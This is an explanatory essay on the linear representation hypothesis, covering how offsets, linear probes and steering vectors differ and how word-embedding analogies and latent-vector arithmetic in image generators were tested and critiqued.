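# How the idea of concepts as directions passed from word embeddings into neural network interpretability

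## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts, such as the sex of a person or the language of a text, as directions in the space of their internal values. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks turn inputs into outputs, rests on it. The idea came to prominence in 2013 through word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. Researchers noticed that subtracting the list for "king" from the list for "queen" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". Related claims followed for image generators, image classifiers and large language models. The name spread much later. For *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted 5 papers up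 to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They judge that a substantial part of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

### Points, directions and neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The units that hold these numbers are called neurons, and the whole list that a layer outputs for one input is called an activation. In a large language model, an activation has thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same with two. The activation (3, 4) is a point three units along one axis and four along the other, or equivalently an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

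The two main operations are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If an activation is (3, 4) and a direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, their dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and this is how far the activation extends in that direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero between two concept vectors is what chance alone would give. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the standard proof that the number of nearly perpendicular directions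 a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension.

A single neuron is also a direction, along one of the axes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) combines two neurons, and a direction in a real network may combine all of them. Interpretability researchers turned from neurons to such mixed directions partly because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reconsiders single neurons by looking at what they contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also found neurons easier to describe and predict than their reputation suggests. Both results are compatible with the idea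 of directions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron of the kind studied there adds its own value times one fixed vector to the running total that later layers take as input. The neuron therefore still writes along a direction, and the dispute is over which directions are the useful units.

### Four claims under one phrase

Researchers who call a concept a direction may mean any of four things.

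1. The offset claim: pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept have activations that differ by roughly the same vector. If h and h′ are the two activations of a pair, then h′ − h ≈ v, with one v for all pairs.
2. The classifier claim: a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b, is enough to tell whether the concept is present.
3. The steering claim: adding a vector to the activation changes the network's output as a change in the concept would, and leaves unrelated properties of the output alone.
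4. The sum claim: every activation is a weighted sum of a few concept vectors from a large stock, h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + …, with most of the weights x equal to zero.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated the first three and noted that it isn't obvious in advance how they relate or which is right. They then proved connections between them under conditions that concern a language model's final layer. Outside those conditions, the connections need a separate argument.

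The offset claim requires the difference between the two members of a pair to be similar from one pair to the next. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that examples with and without the concept have different average activations. A common method subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of examples with it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this needs no training, and that with paired examples the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share. But the averages of any two groups will nearly always differ, so a difference of means exists whether or not the offset claim is true.

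The claim that an activation is a sum of concept vectors can also be trivially true. Any activation with a thousand entries is a weighted sum of a thousand axis vectors, so the claim is informative only because it limits the sum to a few vectors and because those vectors are supposed to represent concepts. Under suitable conditions, this sparsity determines the vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that each activation is built exactly from at most K vectors. It proves that, if the concepts occur in rich enough combinations, any efficient set of vectors that also builds these activations is either the original set or needs at least 2K vectors for some input.

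The sum claim does not guarantee the classifier claim either. Garg and colleagues give each concept two vectors: a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation recovers the concept's strength. In an example adapted from theirs, "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with cat's representation vector gives 5 instead of 2, because part of the vector for "happy" lies in the same direction. The probe vector (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from cat's representation vector, gives the correct value of 2 because it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that a concept's two vectors can be nearly perpendicular to each other. They also show that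 linear recovery can require more neurons than other methods. If at most k concepts out of m are active at once, some decoding method can recover them from on the order of k log(m/k) neurons, while linear recovery of every concept needs a number that grows roughly with k².

Steering can succeed even where the sum claim fails. If activations were sums of concept vectors, and later layers treated them as such, adding more of a vector should produce more of the same concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a trained vector that instead steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. It also describes two vectors that each steer towards a task of their own, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. One can object that these vectors are nothing like the ones a network uses by itself, because an optimiser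 built them to behave this way. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" vectors well enough to exclude them. That seems a fair challenge, though the experiment shows only that directions can behave this way, not how often ordinary ones do.

### Why an offset is not a set of classifier weights

A two-dimensional example shows how the offset claim and the classifier claim differ. Suppose that activations fall into two classes, say French and English texts, and that the offset between the class means is (1, 0). The second entry then has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

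For bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives the weights of the best linear classifier as Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. Here Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), all divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by the difference in means, (1, 0), gives (1, −0.8)/0.36, so the classifier points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

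The −0.8 cancels noise. The second entry alone carries no information about the class, but it shares most of its random variation with the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry removes much of that variation. Scoring by the first entry alone puts the class means 1 standard deviation apart, and a threshold halfway between them sorts about 69% of examples correctly. Along (1, −0.8) the means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.6, which separates the classes by 1.67 standard deviations and raises accuracy to about 80%. Brain-imaging researchers know this effect well. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, a study that predicted reaction times from optical measurements of the brain, warns that channels containing only correlated noise can receive strong weights. The usual remedy in brain imaging, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional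 Connectivity* applies, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. In the two-class example, this gives a vector along (1, 0).

The offset and the weights would have pointed in the same direction if the entries had been uncorrelated and had equal variance. A correlation of 0.8 makes the gap easy to see. Unbalanced training data can also skew a real probe's weights. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in the training data happened to be mostly about men, a classifier for French could build that association into its weights. A difference of means over the same texts would also pick up the association, which is one reason to prefer carefully matched pairs.

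Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that offsets and weights are different kinds of mathematical object. Recording the first neuron in units half the size doubles all its values, so the offset (1, 0) becomes (2, 0). For the classifier to give the same scores as before, the weights must change from (1, −0.8) to (0.5, −0.8). The angle between the two vectors grows from 39 to 58 degrees, although the data and the classifier's decisions are the same. In coordinates that remove the correlation and equalise the variances, the angle is zero. In general, when an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, an offset v becomes Av, while a weight vector w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. Offsets belong to the activation space V, and weights belong to its dual space V*, the space of linear functions that take an activation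 and return a number. Because both are lists of the same length, programs store them alike and researchers routinely compare them by cosine. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion from weights to offsets, other than sending everything to zero, is consistent under every change of coordinates. Converting between them therefore requires first choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

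Park and colleagues show why it is risky to rely on the coordinates a trained network comes with, at least in the final layer. Transforming the activations by a matrix and the output word vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every predicted probability the same, and the training objective depends only on those probabilities. The ordinary dot product therefore has no special status in that layer. Yao and colleagues concede that the geometry of a particular trained network is a fact about that network, but they argue that anyone who generalises from it has to show that it is stable across training runs. They also write that claims about different objects "may both be correct without supporting one another" when no conversion between the objects is stated.

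The choice matters most when someone finds a vector by one method and uses it for another purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the difference of means, which depends only on the centres of the classes, with the weights of a classifier, which are trained to separate the classes. In the example, adding (1, 0) to the activations of one class moves their mean exactly onto the mean of the other. Adding (1, −0.8) also shifts the second entry, whose mean is the same in both classes. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, found that the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, and gave directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

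### Information that is present and information that is used

An activation can contain information that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose the next layer multiplies the second entry of the activation by zero, and no other route carries that entry forward. A classifier may recover a concept from the entry perfectly, but the entry cannot affect the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation, which concerns the path from input to activation, from representation use, which concerns the path from activation to output. By their definitions, a concept's representation is formed if some linear function of the activation predicts the concept with an error below a stated tolerance, and used if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the network's behaviour. Testing use therefore requires an intervention, since offsets and classifiers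 give evidence only about formation.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measured how much the directions a probe relies on can differ from those the model uses. It compared linear probes (classifiers or regressions that recover a property from activations) fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises only prediction error, with probes fitted by ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. The researchers then tested the directions each probe relied on by swapping in values from other inputs. The least-squares probes had put their weight on directions with almost no effect on the output, and the ridge probes on directions with strong effects. In one test system, 0.915 of the least-squares probe's weight was on a single direction along which the activations barely varied (a variance of 10⁻¹⁸). On the language model Llama-2-7B the weight was more spread out, so the researchers searched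 all combinations of the 100 heaviest directions for one with a causal effect, and found none. Those directions carried only 34.8% of the weight, so the search left out most of it. Even so, changing the fitting method was enough to change whether the probe relied on directions the model uses.

### What one line of research can take from another

When researchers apply the idea of directions to a new kind of network, they may be borrowing a finding, a method, an explanation or only a precedent. A finding is a measured result, for instance that word pairs of a certain sort share an offset. A method is a procedure, such as averaging differences or training a linear classifier, and it can work in a new setting even if the theory that inspired it is false. An explanation is an account of why linear structure should arise, and it holds wherever its assumptions hold. A precedent is a case where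 something worked elsewhere, which is a good reason to run an experiment but adds very little to the evidence from the experiment itself.

Evidence carries over to a new system only if someone retested the same one of the four claims there, or if there was a specific reason to expect it to hold. A successful classifier in a language model does not confirm that the model has the constant offsets of word embeddings, nor does a working steering vector confirm that activations are sums. Lee and colleagues also want researchers to specify the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data for every claim, because results vary with each of these. They add that the loose version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute.

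The proofs by Park and colleagues give a specific but limited reason to treat concepts as directions. They depend on how a language model turns its last activation into word probabilities, so they apply to any model that ends in the same step. They do not apply to the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues report that experimenters tend to find linear probes and steering most effective. A paper that cites the proofs to justify steering in a middle layer therefore has a precedent and a method, but not evidence. Its experiments may still be sound, but they have to provide that evidence themselves, and they need a control, such as a random direction, to show what result the method gives when there is nothing to find.

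## What did the word-vector analogies of 2013 show?

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the arithmetic behind the "king" and "queen" analogy in 1973, forty years before word embeddings made it famous. Their paper, *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, presented it as a theory of how people solve analogies. They treated concepts as points in a space. For animals, the axes were roughly size, ferocity and humanness. In this theory, A is to B as C is to D if the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D, so that the four points form a parallelogram. Three of the points therefore determine where an ideal fourth would lie, and people should prefer the answers closest to it. In two experiments, people ranked the possible answers, and their rankings supported the theory.

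In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, that the same arithmetic worked on vectors that a neural network had learned from text, though the network had not been trained on analogies. The network was a recurrent language model, which reads a text word by word, carries an internal state forward and predicts the next word. The vectors did not come from word2vec, the embedding software released the same year.

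### The offset method and its first scores

An analogy question has the form "a is to a′ as b is to ?". The offset method computes the vector

x = b − a + a′

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to x. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", x is king − man + woman. This is the parallelogram rule with angle in place of distance.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested the method on 8,000 questions about the grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, such as "good is to best as smart is to ?". The answer could be any word in the vocabulary, so guessing would score close to zero. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) used the same questions to compare models, and vectors of 640 numbers from the recurrent network got 35% right. None of the questions concerned male and female, so the most famous example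 was an illustration that did not count towards the score. To test relations of meaning, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used an existing competition in which a program only has to rank the word pairs it is given. They used a different formula there, which compares only the directions of the two offsets. Their paper did not mention the switch, but Levy and Goldberg confirmed it by writing to them (*Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, 2014).

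*Efficient Estimation* introduced the models used in word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues removed the slow hidden layer of earlier networks so that they could train on far more text. Their skip-gram model learns its vectors by predicting the words that surround each word. They also wrote a larger test, with 10,675 questions about grammar and 8,869 about meaning, which covered capitals, currencies, the states of US cities, and male and female words. With the same training text and vectors of the same size, the recurrent network correctly answered 9% of the questions about meaning and 36% of those about grammar, while skip-gram answered 55% and 59%. So the semantic regularity for which the 2013 work is best known was weak in the recurrent network's vectors, where researchers first noticed it. The best skip-gram model, trained on six billion words of news, reached 65.6% overall.

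The evidence is narrower than the number of questions suggests. Mikolov and colleagues made about 2,500 of the questions by pairing entries in a list of 68 cities, so one badly placed vector can cause many wrong answers. They also counted synonyms as mistakes, which lowers the scores. They mentioned only in a parenthesis that the search for the nearest word skips the words in the question, but this rule raises the scores substantially.

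### The same analogies from plain counts

To test whether the neural network was responsible for the regularity, Levy and Goldberg built vectors for the same vocabulary by counting instead. For each word in Wikipedia, they counted the words that appeared one or two places before or after it, with a separate count for each position. They then replaced each count with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occurred together and how often they would by chance, and set negative values to zero. With a vocabulary of about 190,000 words and four positions, each vector has some 760,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. Each entry has a plain meaning, such as how strongly a word is associated with having "majesty" just before it.

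With the offset method, these count vectors answered 45.1% of the word2vec questions, against 62.7% for skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. To find out why they lagged, Levy and Goldberg rewrote the formula. If all word vectors have length one, looking for the word closest to b − a + a′ is the same as looking for the word w that maximises

cos(w, b) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, a′).

In other words, the method picks a word that is similar to "king", similar to "woman" and unlike "man". One large similarity can outweigh the others in such a sum. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", both kinds of vectors gave Mosul. In the count vectors, Mosul's similarity to England, minus its similarity to London, plus its similarity to Baghdad is 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244. The same sum for Iraq is 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. Iraq is much more similar to England than Mosul is, since both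 are countries, but the similarities to England are too small to make up for Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two wanted similarities and divided by the unwanted one. This gave Iraq as the answer and raised the count vectors' accuracy from 45.1% to 68.2%, slightly above skip-gram's 66.7%.

They concluded that the network preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering them. The evidence for this is good, because both kinds of vectors were built from the same text and scored on the same test. The count vectors did better on common capitals (99% against 91%), and the network's vectors did better on family words such as brother and sister (76% against 60%). Later theories tried to explain why the counts have this structure.

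The rewritten formula also means that a correct answer may not show that the two offsets are similar, since a word can score well just by being close to "king" and "woman". When Levy and Goldberg tried the formula that uses only the direction of the offset, accuracy on the word2vec questions fell to 14.5% for skip-gram and below 1% for the count-based vectors. They attribute this to the many words that lie in a feminine direction from "king" without being royal. The offset narrows the search, but much of the accuracy depends on similarity to the question's words.

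### When the question's own words may be answers

The exclusion rule can let an analogy pass the test even when the two offsets differ greatly in length. Suppose the vectors are man (1, 0), woman (1, 0.3), king (4, 0.5) and queen (4, 1.5). Then king − man + woman is (4, 0.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.997 with king, 0.996 with woman, 0.987 with queen and 0.981 with man. Queen ranks third and becomes the answer only because the rule excludes the other three words. The test would count this as a success, even though the offset from king to queen, (0, 1), is more than three times as long as the offset from man to woman, (0, 0.3).

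The rule would return queen even if the offset pointed the wrong way. If we add a fifth word, cabbage, at (1, 4), and subtract the man-to-woman offset from king instead of adding it, the result is (4, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.95 with queen and 0.29 with cabbage, so the answer is still queen, because queen is the closest word to king that the rule allows.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured both effects in real embeddings. When the words in the question were allowed as answers, the method returned b, the equivalent of "king", in 93% of cases and a′, the equivalent of "woman", in another 5%. With those words excluded again, returning the nearest neighbour of b gave the right plural for 70% of nouns, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore reflect only that words such as "banana" and "bananas"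 have similar vectors.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found a smaller but still large effect in the standard word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy on the word2vec questions fell from 74% to 21% when they allowed the question's words as answers. A typical result was that man is to king as woman is to king. Excluding the question's words also matters for claims about gender bias, because software that does this cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" with "doctor".

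The rule is reasonable for solving analogies, since a person who understood the task wouldn't repeat a word from the question either. Linzen accepts this, but replies that the scores were supposed to be evidence about the geometry of the vectors, and the rule is part of the solver rather than that geometry. Scores obtained with the rule are therefore misleading as evidence that x lands near the answer.

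Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out when x is closer to queen than to king. For word vectors of length one, the dot product of the man-to-woman and king-to-queen offsets must exceed 1 − cos(king, queen). This is half the squared length of the king-to-queen offset, so the man-to-woman offset must extend more than halfway along it. In the example above, the man-to-woman offset is too short and covers only 0.3 of the distance. If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets have similar lengths but that their cosines are usually well below 0.5, so real embeddings mostly fail the condition because the offsets point in different directions.

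Even so, the offset adds information that closeness alone does not supply. In Linzen's main set of vectors, the offset method with the exclusion rule averaged 60% accuracy across categories, while choosing the nearest neighbour of b averaged only 24%. In another set, trained with a narrower window of surrounding words, the figures were 53% and 11%. Linzen's reversal test suggests that the information is rough, however. The same offset should work in both directions, from Athens to Greece and from Greece to Athens, but reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals.

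### A wider range of relations

The word2vec questions covered few relations and covered them unevenly. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that two categories about capitals made up 57% of the semantic questions. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflections, such as follow to followed, and ten are derivations, where a prefix or suffix makes a new word, such as able to unable. Ten are encyclopedic facts, such as Athens to Greece, and ten are lexicographic relations, such as synonyms and opposites. BATS accepts any of the acceptable answers when there are several, such as mammal or canine for dog.

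GloVe, another widely used embedding, scored far lower on BATS than on the older test. Lee and colleagues cite a fall from 75%, the figure its creators had reported, to under 30%. Gladkova and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran both tests on the same GloVe vectors, which they had trained themselves. The vectors scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS, and the difference comes entirely from the tests' choice of relations and words.

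Their results for compressed count vectors varied widely by relation. Across context-window widths, accuracy peaked at 79% for capitals, 71% for regular plurals and 25% for male to female, the relation in the famous example. It never passed 4% for adding "-able" to a verb and stayed at zero for matching animals to their shelters (fox to den). Levy and Goldberg had measured 76% for family words on skip-gram vectors, so accuracy on even this one relation depends heavily on the vectors, the word list and the search formula. A typical error on BATS was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to ?" with "potatoes", because the exclusion rule had removed "potato" and the method returned the next closest word.

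A low score could mean that the embedding lacks the relation, or that the offset method fails to find it. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) separated these possibilities by trying better search methods on the same vectors. One method averaged the offsets of about 48 pairs instead of using one. Averaging dilutes the peculiarities of individual words, such as "queen" also being the name of a band. On skip-gram vectors, this raised the score for inflections from 61% to 70% and for derivations from 11% to 15%. The other method replaced offsets with a linear classifier trained to recognise the class of the answer, such as capital cities. It multiplied the classifier's probability for each candidate by the candidate's similarity to the word in the question. If that word was "France", the method in effect looked for the closest capital. This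 raised the scores to 87% for inflections and 46% for derivations.

Much of the missing information was therefore in the vectors, but not as a constant offset. A linear classifier can easily identify a word's class even when the offset between a word and its partner varies from pair to pair. Accuracy on lexicographic relations stayed low under every method, at 15% with the classifier, perhaps because synonyms do not form a class that a classifier could learn. Drozd and colleagues also tried training a classifier directly on the offsets, without success.

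### Measuring the offsets themselves

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) argued against using word-vector analogies as a benchmark or as a model of how embeddings represent linguistic relations. They found that the offset method and two more accurate alternatives all depended on how similar the word vectors already were.

Fournier and colleagues agreed about the benchmark but thought the main question was still open, so they compared the offsets directly. The average cosine between offsets can be positive even if the paired words are unrelated. If countries cluster in one region of the space and capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. So they kept the first word of each pair, shuffled the second words, and checked whether the true offsets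 were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between two true offsets exceeds a cosine between two shuffled ones. It is 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel and 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference.

The earlier tests lacked this control. With it, most of the apparent direction for encyclopedic relations, which cover facts about the world, turned out to be a difference between classes of words. In word2vec vectors, the average cosine between offsets for these relations was 0.198 with true pairs and 0.170 with shuffled ones. The average was even higher, at 0.260, for pairs that joined words from two different encyclopedic relations and so expressed no relation at all. Shuffling had a larger effect on inflections, cutting the average from 0.295 to 0.111.

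The table combines these consistency scores with the accuracies that Drozd and colleagues measured. Both are for skip-gram vectors, but the two groups' vectors were trained on different texts.

| Type of relation | Example | Accuracy, one offset | Accuracy, classifier and similarity | Pairing consistency (chance = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow → followed | 61% | 87% | 0.851 |
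| Derivation | able → unable | 11% | 46% | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens → Greece | 27% | 44% | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | sofa → couch | 9% | 15% | 0.539 |

Inflections scored best on every measure. Derivations did badly on the analogy test, scoring less than half as high as encyclopedic relations, but their offsets were more consistent. Capitals probably scored well largely because the offset leads from countries to capitals in general, and the vector for Paris is already close to the one for France. That is useful for answering questions, but it is weaker than a "capital of" direction that leads from each country to its own capital.

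The pattern also appeared in embeddings other than word2vec. Fournier and colleagues tested six embeddings, and inflections had the highest or second-highest consistency in each. Newer embeddings do better on derivations but are still weak on relations of meaning. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024), vectors from OpenAI's ADA-002 model scored 76% on inflections and 68% on derivations with the ordinary offset method, but only 12% on encyclopedic and 10% on lexicographic relations.

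### What others could borrow

The strict form of the offset claim, that every pair in a relation shares one vector, was false even for inflections. If each offset is the sum of a part common to the relation and a part specific to the pair, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, then an average cosine of 0.295 means that the common part accounts for about 30% of an offset's squared length. This is far more than chance would produce in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and it is enough to be useful, especially after averaging over many pairs. But success with verb endings is weak evidence that another relation will work, and the results for relations of meaning were mixed at best.

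The experiments also used only fixed vectors for single words. None added an offset to a running network's activations to see whether its output changed, or tested whether each vector was a sum of vectors for a few concepts. Levy and Goldberg had traced the regularity to word counts, so the analogies gave no particular reason to expect it in a network trained on images.

Researchers could still adopt the procedure of subtracting and averaging vectors. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that using ten example pairs instead of one raised accuracy by about ten points, and the average offset over a set of pairs is exactly the difference of means that later work would use on activations. Researchers could also reuse the king and queen equation as an example. Lee and colleagues (2026) begin with it and think the discovery likely helped make linear representations prominent. The example was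 also easy to reproduce, because the original word2vec code and gensim, a popular library for working with embeddings, both exclude the question's words from the answers by default. Someone who typed in king − man + woman would therefore not have seen "king" come back.

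## What did vector arithmetic on generated images test?

In 2015 researchers tried the king and queen arithmetic on generative models, networks that produce new images resembling their training data. Such a model turns a latent vector, often a hundred or more random numbers, into an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) does this with a generator, which trains against a second network, the discriminator, that estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. The generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an image into a latent vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into an image. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and latent vectors that stray from a chosen distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Both kinds of training encourage the model to produce a plausible image from almost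 any vector drawn from that distribution.

### A smile from nine latent vectors

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, cited the king and queen example from word vectors and asked whether a GAN's latent vectors had similar structure. They trained their model, DCGAN, on about 350,000 face images from the web. When they took latent vectors for smiling women, subtracted vectors for women with neutral expressions and added vectors for men with neutral expressions, the generator produced an image of a smiling man. In their other well-known example, described in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a man with glasses minus a man without glasses plus a woman without glasses gave a woman with glasses.

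Radford and colleagues averaged three latent vectors for each concept because the results with single vectors were unstable. Averaging dilutes features peculiar to one face, as averaging word offsets dilutes those peculiar to one word pair. It also changes the length of the result. If a, b and c are independent latent vectors, each entry of a − b + c has three times the usual variance, so the vector is about 1.7 times too long and lies where the generator has had little training. Averaging three vectors for each term cuts the term's variance to a third, which brings the result back to the usual length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the corrected length rather than from better isolating the concepts.

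Excluding the input words as possible answers had inflated the word analogy scores. The image test avoids this problem because the generator draws an image directly from the computed vector. If the sum had stayed too close to "neutral man", the image would have shown a neutral man. The experiment also tested the steering claim, which the word experiments had not. But the latent vector is the generator's input, so the result provides little evidence about what its internal layers represent.

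The evidence was thin. Radford and colleagues compared the vector arithmetic only with the same arithmetic on pixels, which produced noisy, overlapping faces. They did not report a success rate or try random directions. Elsewhere in the paper, they did score the discriminator's features on standard benchmarks and compare its filters with random ones. Their "turn" vector, the difference between averages of faces looking left and right, was a somewhat better test because they applied it to new random faces. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile example on a later GAN and again judged the result by eye.

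### Attribute vectors and what they pick up by accident

A plain GAN has no encoder, so it cannot convert a photograph into a latent vector. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, added an encoder by combining a GAN with a VAE. They named the word-vector work as their inspiration. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, but trained the model without the labels. Afterwards they encoded every image and, for each attribute, subtracted the mean latent vector of the images without it from the mean of those with it. Adding the resulting vector for a fringe to a face's latent vector gave the face a fringe that matched its hair. The vector for "male" also tended to add a moustache, because the two attributes often occur together in CelebA.

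White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into the same problem with a "smile vector" he had used in an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs. Removing a smile also made faces look more male, because men make up 35% of the faces labelled as smiling in CelebA and 48% of the others. If the two attributes add, the smile vector contains about 13% of the male-to-female offset. The problem is much larger for open mouths. 75% of smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the rest, so the smile vector also contains about half of an "open mouth" vector. White duplicated images to balance the groups and recomputed the means, which removed the visible gender shift and made it possible to control smile and mouth separately.

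Balancing needs a label for the unwanted attribute, and sometimes there is none. When White subtracted CelebA's "blurry" vector to sharpen images, they also became brighter, apparently because people had labelled dark photographs as blurry. He solved this by blurring the training images himself and computing a new blur vector, the mean of the blurred copies minus the mean of the originals. Each copy differed from its original only in blur, and such matched pairs are hard to get for an attribute like smiling.

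White also made an early attempt to measure how well such vectors captured their attributes. He classified each face by taking the dot product of its encoding with each attribute vector. Accuracy averaged 86% over the 40 attributes for a VAE and 84% for a GAN with an encoder. These averages overstate how well the method works, because a rule that always answers "no" is highly accurate for a rare attribute such as baldness. The results for smiling are more informative because close to half the faces are smiling. The VAE's vector reached 87% on that attribute, and the GAN's only 68%.

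### The same arithmetic in a classifier

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues edited images without a generative model in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016). They used the activations of three layers of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. To give a man a moustache, they picked the 100 most similar faces with a moustache and the 100 most similar without, and added the difference between the two groups' mean activations to the activations of his photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of an image until the image produced the new activations.

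In a blind comparison, 136 online workers judged 38 photographs with six attributes each. They preferred the method to the older model by Larsen and colleagues by 12 to 1, with ratios ranging from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. This doesn't show that VGG-19 has the better directions, because the workers also had to consider whether the person was still recognisable, and the older model often produced the right attribute but lost the person's identity.

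Upchurch and colleagues reasoned that if a network can linearly separate faces with and without beards, then moving along a single vector should be enough to add a beard. This does not follow, since a good classifier's weights need not be a good direction to move in, but their experiment gave evidence that the method works on aligned faces. It failed on unaligned images, because the average only works if moustaches appear in the same place in each image, and it could not rotate objects. The researchers concluded that editing face attributes was too simple a task to show off generative models.

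### Boundaries measured on half a million faces

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen, Gu and colleagues tested the classifier claim directly on a GAN. For their method, InterFaceGAN, they assumed that a flat boundary in the latent space separates, say, smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for five attributes. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them to predict the attribute from the latent vector. They tested it on the remaining 30% and on the other 480,000 faces.

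| Attribute | Accuracy, clear cases | Accuracy, all other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column leaves out every ambiguous face, so the second better shows how well a flat boundary fits the space. Some of the drop must come from the scoring network's mistakes on borderline faces. Glasses are also rare in this GAN's images, so always answering "no" might beat 80.1%.

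Shen and colleagues edited a face by moving its latent vector perpendicular to the boundary. The classifier's weights should nearly match the difference of means, because the entries of a Gaussian latent vector are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Small steps worked well, but beyond about five units from the boundary, where random latent vectors almost never lie, the face no longer looked like the same person.

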